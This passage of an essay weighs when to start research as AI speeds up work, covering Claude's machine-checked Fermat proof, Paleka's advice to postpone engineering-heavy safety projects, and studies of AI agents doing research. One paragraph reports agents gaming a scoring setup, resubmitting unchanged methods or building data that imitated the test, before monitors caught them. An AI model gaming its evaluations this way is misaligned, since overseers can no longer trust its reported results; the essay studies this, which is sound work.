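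| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude, August 2026 | Mathlib, published proofs and parts of two human Lean projects | 11 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude, reported November 2026 | 60 statements, an outline, definitions and 47 lemmas | 28.7 hours |

Buzzard's case is the most instructive because Claude took a different route from his. His project avoids the Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet theorems and, for now, assumes other deep results, including Mazur's theorem. Those three theorems were among the hardest parts of Claude's proof, and his Lean code could have been little direct help with them. The agents did use his blueprint for the opening step and adapted some of his files for part of Wiles's modularity argument. Without his project, Claude would probably have taken somewhat longer but still finished.

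The count of 106 files understates how much Claude relied on people's work. The whole proof rests on Mathlib, which includes some of the work of Buzzard's team because the team moves its general results there as it goes. The older flt-regular project also mattered more than its size suggests. According to Buzzard, Claude's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and flt-regular covers the odd primes below that. Both Fermat runs also depended on the mathematics in the published proofs, which human experts had spent decades working out.

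Anyone who only wanted a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have lost very little by waiting until August 2026, but nobody could have planned on this in 2024. Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* reports an estimate that people would have needed ten years to formalize the proof. If speed had grown smoothly from ten years per proof in October 2024 to 11 days in August 2026, it would have doubled every 2.6 months, much faster than computers have ever improved. More likely, no AI system could formalize the proof at all until shortly before one did it in days. Buzzard told *Nature* that two years earlier the idea had been fantasy.

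### What the teams say is left

Buzzard was excited by the result, although he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right and wrote that the Lean version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He is interested in the prospect of checking the rest of his field, where some papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" and may not be written down anywhere.

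Most of his job also remains to be done. His grant commits him to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to producing a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document, and Claude's code is far from ready to go into Mathlib. An assessment that Claude wrote for Anthropic two weeks after the run found that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Updating to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19% of the main proof files, and a full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

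Even tidy AI code would have to wait for human review. Mathlib has around 3,000 open submissions, more than 600 of them awaiting review, and The Next Web reports that the library does not accept reviews by AI. Reviewers are also reluctant to spend time on AI-generated submissions, most of which are poor. Amdahl's law applies again here, because once machines write Lean this quickly, the time people need to read it limits how fast the library grows.

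The sphere packing team had a similar reaction. Hariharan and colleagues quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who wrote that nobody had doubted Viazovska's result and that the participants wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work. Gauss's quick proof achieved only part of that. The team is now cleaning up the code, checking how closely it follows the intended proof, and planning to extend the argument about paths to cover more general shapes. The team may also replace some of Gauss's proofs with new ones.

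For students, the order of events matters more. Hariharan had used the sphere packing work for his master's project at Imperial College, and Gauss's work doesn't undo that. A student still planning a thesis around the main theorem is in a worse position, because an examiner can't give credit for a proof that a company finished first. Such a thesis can still offer explanation, generalization and reusable code, which may be more useful to other mathematicians but are harder to present as a single achievement. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that an OpenAI model had "solved entire research programmes" and that the young researchers affected had little time to adapt. In a lecture at Caltech in October 2026, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimizing for it blindly now harms mathematics.

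The same tension then arose with a new theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians also confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

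Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before but had not finished writing it up when a colleague announced the 900-page draft, a few hours after Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians were still reading the draft later that month. If it is correct, Masullo missed being first by less than a day, and people may still learn why the hypothesis is true more quickly from his draft than from Alpöge's proof.

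## AI safety research: projects that could wait for better AI

The people who began formalizing proofs in 2024 could not have known how soon AI would overtake them. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, follow the technology closely, and some have tried to plan their work around its progress. In January 2025 one of them, Daniel Paleka, wrote on the forum LessWrong that his New Year's resolution was not to work on a bigger project unless he had a clear reason for doing it now.

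Paleka's argument was mainly about engineering. AI had been making research code faster to write every year since 2021, but it had helped much less with skills such as coming up with ideas. Most safety researchers have more half-formed ideas than time to try them, and he argued that they could leave the engineering-heavy ones as written plans until an AI agent could carry them out.

### An audit of five papers

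Paleka tested the idea on the five papers he contributed to in 2024, asking whether each would have been better done later.

| Subject of the paper | His verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting part of a commercial language model | Well timed | Researchers should normally publish a security flaw at once |
| A survey of open problems in AI safety | Well timed | Other researchers use it as a reference |
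| Data from a contest in attacking and defending language models | Mistimed | Most of the work went into building the platform, and the models are now outdated |
| A single direction inside a model that controls whether it refuses a request | Well timed | Others built on it, including a team at Meta |
| Checking whether AI forecasters contradict themselves | Mistimed | It took a lot of engineering and ran to 56 pages before good AI forecasters existed |

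He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, although only two of the five verdicts are clearly negative. Even a well-timed project could contain work he might have saved by waiting. His part of the first paper was about ten pages of mathematics and tinkering with algorithms, which he thought he could do in days with the tools expected in 2025.

This is one person's judgement of his own work, made within about a year of doing it. Paleka also didn't account for what other groups would have done. Another team independently did much of the extraction work and published a week later, so the result would have appeared even if he had waited. He also thought that working on the papers had made him a better researcher, a benefit that isn't included in an audit of finished papers.

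He listed five kinds of work that may be worth doing straight away:

- security research that loses its value with delay, such as finding a flaw before an attacker does
- research that unblocks the researcher or others on a problem they were going to work on anyway
- projects that build important skills which will not soon become obsolete
- studies of current AI systems that bear on a live technical or policy debate
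- demonstrations meant to get many researchers thinking about a new problem

He considered the last two worthwhile only if the author has the standing, or a concrete plan, to reach the right people before AI advances further, because ideas take time to spread.

### Saving labour instead of time

Paleka suggested planning on total coding time halving each year, and writing down why a project must be done this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. This advice aims to save work, whereas the starship crew wants to arrive as early as possible. If coding time halves each year, a 12-month coding project is shorter than the break-even length, so delaying it means less work but a later result.

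Suppose that nobody needs the result until month 24. The researcher who wants to spend the least labour should start as late as the deadline allows. With N for the job length, h for the doubling time and D for the deadline, the latest start s is the one that satisfies

s + N·2^(−s/h) = D

With N and h both 12 and D at 24, s is about 20.3 months, and the project then takes 3.7 months of work instead of 12. This plan has no slack, so if tools double in speed every 24 months instead of 12, the work takes 6.7 months and ends at month 27, three months after the deadline. The table compares this plan with earlier starts, with all figures in months.

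| Start | Work, doubling every 12 months | Finish | Work, doubling every 24 months | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| 16.5 | 4.6 | 21.1 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| 20.3 | 3.7 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 27.0 |

Starting at month 12 meets the deadline even if the tools stop improving, and it halves the labour if Paleka's rate holds. Waiting the remaining 8.3 months saves only another 2.3 months of work, and all the risk of missing the deadline comes from that extra wait.

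Many projects have no fixed deadline, but their results are still worth more early than late. Let v be the cost of getting the result one month later, measured in months of the researcher's labour. The total cost is then the labour plus v times the finishing date, and the same step that gave the break-even length L gives the length of work that should remain on the best starting day:

N·2^(−s/h) = L · v / (1 + v)

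If delay does great harm, the fraction is close to 1, which gives the ordinary break-even length. The fraction is zero if delay does no harm, and the researcher never starts. For the 12-month project, waiting 5.7 months is justified if each month of delay is as bad as losing a month of labour. Starting today is best only if a month's delay is worse than losing about 2.3 months of labour. For a two-month project the threshold is about four days of labour, so small projects should nearly always go ahead, which fits Paleka's restriction of his rule to bigger ones.

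The labour saved by waiting is valuable only if the researcher has other useful work to do in the meantime. Suppose a researcher has two 12-month projects, one all coding and the other all thinking that better tools will not shorten. If the coding comes first, the two projects take 24 months. If the thinking comes first, better tools will have cut the coding to six months by the time it begins, and the two projects take 18 months. The coding project finishes in month 18 instead of month 12, but both projects are complete six months sooner.

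### Learning, and switching tools midway

Ethan Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing raises two objections to waiting that the formula leaves out. The first is what he calls a learning trap, in which someone who leaves a task to a future AI never learns how to do it and may then be unable to direct the AI. He suggests that people who start anyway should run the project more experimentally, to learn as much as possible. The second is Kennedy's incentive trap, which Mollick applies to ordinary motivation. Someone can put off everything in the hope that an AI will one day do it, and lose the enjoyment of doing it themselves.

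He also warns that the meaning of a task may change before the project ends. Paleka's contest paper is an example, because its findings about attack and defence depended on models that people soon stopped using.

A reader replied to Mollick that the starship is a poor comparison, because a project under way can switch to each new model as it comes out. It also brings its own data sets, its tests and its understanding of the problem. If switching costs nothing, the work done by month t is L·(2^(t/h) − 1), measured in months at today's speed, and the project finishes after

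h · log₂(1 + N / L)

If a project can adopt better tools as they arrive, and tool speed doubles every 12 months, a 12-month project begun today finishes in 9.1 months. A 36-month project finishes in 19.5 months, whereas the best plan that uses one tool throughout takes 30, including the wait. Waiting can therefore never bring an earlier finish, however long the job, but it does save labour. The 12-month project, started as late as possible for a deadline at month 24, would take 3.3 months of work instead of 9.1. So the reply refutes the argument that an early starter will be overtaken, but not Paleka's advice, which is about scarce researcher time.

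### Work that is worth more early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He wrote it in July 2014, before AI could write research code, when the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

Ord's main reason for delay was *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Better tools were only one of the benefits of waiting that he listed.

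He set four effects against it:

1. Course setting: the earlier a movement corrects its direction, the less effort it wastes.
2. Self-improvement: people use a skill for longer if they acquire it sooner.
3. Growth: an hour spent early on recruiting others could bring a hundred hours of work later.
4. Serial depth: some research has stages that must follow one another, and extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

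Ord thought it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He offered no data for these guesses, and he was thinking of a threat 25 to 35 years away. If the danger is only a few years off, there is much less to learn by waiting.

Three of Paleka's five reasons for starting now closely match reasons on Ord's list. Gaining skills is a form of self-improvement, new research agendas set a course, and unblocking other people matters because research has stages. Paleka's other two reasons, security flaws and studies of current systems, have no equivalent on the list because Ord was writing in 2014 about AI systems that did not yet exist.

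### Has coding time halved each year?

The best measurement of a whole workplace comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

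In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. At face value, the time per change halved almost exactly on Paleka's schedule. But the company was changing over the same months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. If that increase took a year, the time per change would halve in about 22 months. That is close to the slow case in the table above, where the researcher who started at month 20.3 missed the deadline.

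The figure is uncertain for several reasons. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the comparison is not a true experiment. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so a count of changes understates the extra code. But the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Safety researchers mostly write new code, so the larger gain is probably the better guide for them.

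The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, but this crude test would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

A measure closer to research comes from OpenAI's own staff. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan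 casi la* (2026).

The breakdown by kind of task does not fit a simple split between coding and thinking. Combining OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
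| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models efficiently | 25% |

Agents did worst at a kind of programming. A safety researcher can expect more help from them with a quick analysis of experimental results than with reliable infrastructure, though both would count as engineering under Paleka's advice.

These gains also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. Few safety researchers outside the large companies could spend that much, so their coding time may be falling more slowly.

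### Open questions and measurable ones

If engineering takes up most of a project's time, faster engineering shortens most of the project. The AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work this way. They considered forming hypotheses and planning vital but relatively quick, and they expected engineering to drive automation first. Two studies published in August 2026 tested how far AI had progressed on each part of the work, and both used Claude Opus 4.8.

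Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when data differs from what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results like conference submissions.

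The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, since nine of the 11 collaborators who gave predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors'. They tested these on small or artificial data sets, dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never started again from a different idea. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way but used up its budget in about two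 days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the graders' main complaint, that the data and experiments were badly chosen, matched the AI reviews, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

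In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in language models, such as flattering the user, making claims that the information available to the model suggests are false, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way of training a small model to correct the fault, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again with access to the other agents' results.

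The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall if any one of those results didn't improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

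The best methods reduced all ten faults, both on a test that the agents never saw and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost roughly $130 over that time, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

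The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted 30 ideas in total and could not refine them afterwards, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help, which suggests that on problems of this kind, a researcher's choice of direction adds little once the test exists.

The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score or by building training data that imitated the test. Monitors caught these cases and none became a reported result, but someone had to set up the monitors.

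Both studies used the same model, and the obvious difference is that one set of agents had a reliable score to improve and could run quick experiments. A score alone may not be enough, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a human paper the models had not seen. The models' best attempts gained only 15% as much as the human method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They were measured against a finished method, which is a harder standard than the untested proposal Chen and colleagues used.

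Earlier human work mattered even where the agents won. The agents' methods against jailbreaks built on the refusal direction paper, which Paleka had co-written and judged well timed. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Each condition was a single run, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Paleka's view that the paper helped later work.

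The researcher David Africa had made a similar distinction in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). He forecast that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work within six to 12 months. He expected it to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling people's speed, with no sudden change within 18 months. Three of the five research programmes he considered had not yet found the right precise question, so he advised against funding people mainly to implement things. Africa was one of the graders for Kirgis and colleagues, so their result is not fully independent support for his forecast.

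There are early signs that AI is beginning to play a part in choosing ideas too. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

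A researcher can include this split in the labour calculation. If only half of the 12-month project speeds up, the work takes 8.4 months instead of 3.7, so the latest start for a month-24 deadline moves from month 20.3 to about month 15.6. The wait is then best spent on the half that does not speed up. For a fault like those Chen and colleagues studied, this means deciding what to measure and building a test that an agent can't easily game.

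### When will the results be needed?

A rule proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the date of use explicit. It is inefficient to start a research project now if

date the better tool arrives + time the project takes with that tool ≤ date anyone will use the result

A five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus could wait for better research tools without any loss, because nobody will be able to reach those resources for a long time. This reasoning is sound, but it requires knowing when the results will be needed, and AI safety researchers don't know that.

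In AI safety, the better tool may also arrive at about the time people need the results. An AI that can do most safety research by itself may be the kind of system that the research was supposed to make safe, which would leave no time to use it for that research. One reader of Paleka's post imagined safety researchers preparing for a final sprint just before AI becomes too strong to control, and worried that they might mistime it.

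The date may also be getting closer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that the capabilities of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. METR estimated that AI might account for 80% of the speed-up, but called this figure uncertain. It also said that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the research work must have sped up by far more than the growth in capabilities, because AI assistance does not by itself give a company more chips or data.

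Faster AI progress shortens both coding projects and the time left to do them, but the two effects need not cancel. Suppose the researcher with the 12-month project learns that the deadline is month 18, not month 24. Even if tools had been improving 1.9 times as fast all along, the latest safe start would be about month 16. Someone who had planned to begin at month 20.3 would not have started by the deadline, while someone who began at month 12 would finish on time even if tools improved at the original rate.

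Chen and colleagues worry that safety work will speed up less than the rest of AI research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and a few tests to score. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, and each attempt to fix one could need many long runs. Faster coding helps such a project little, and the project has the stages that Ord described, so waiting for better AI would save less labour and lose time that cannot be recovered.
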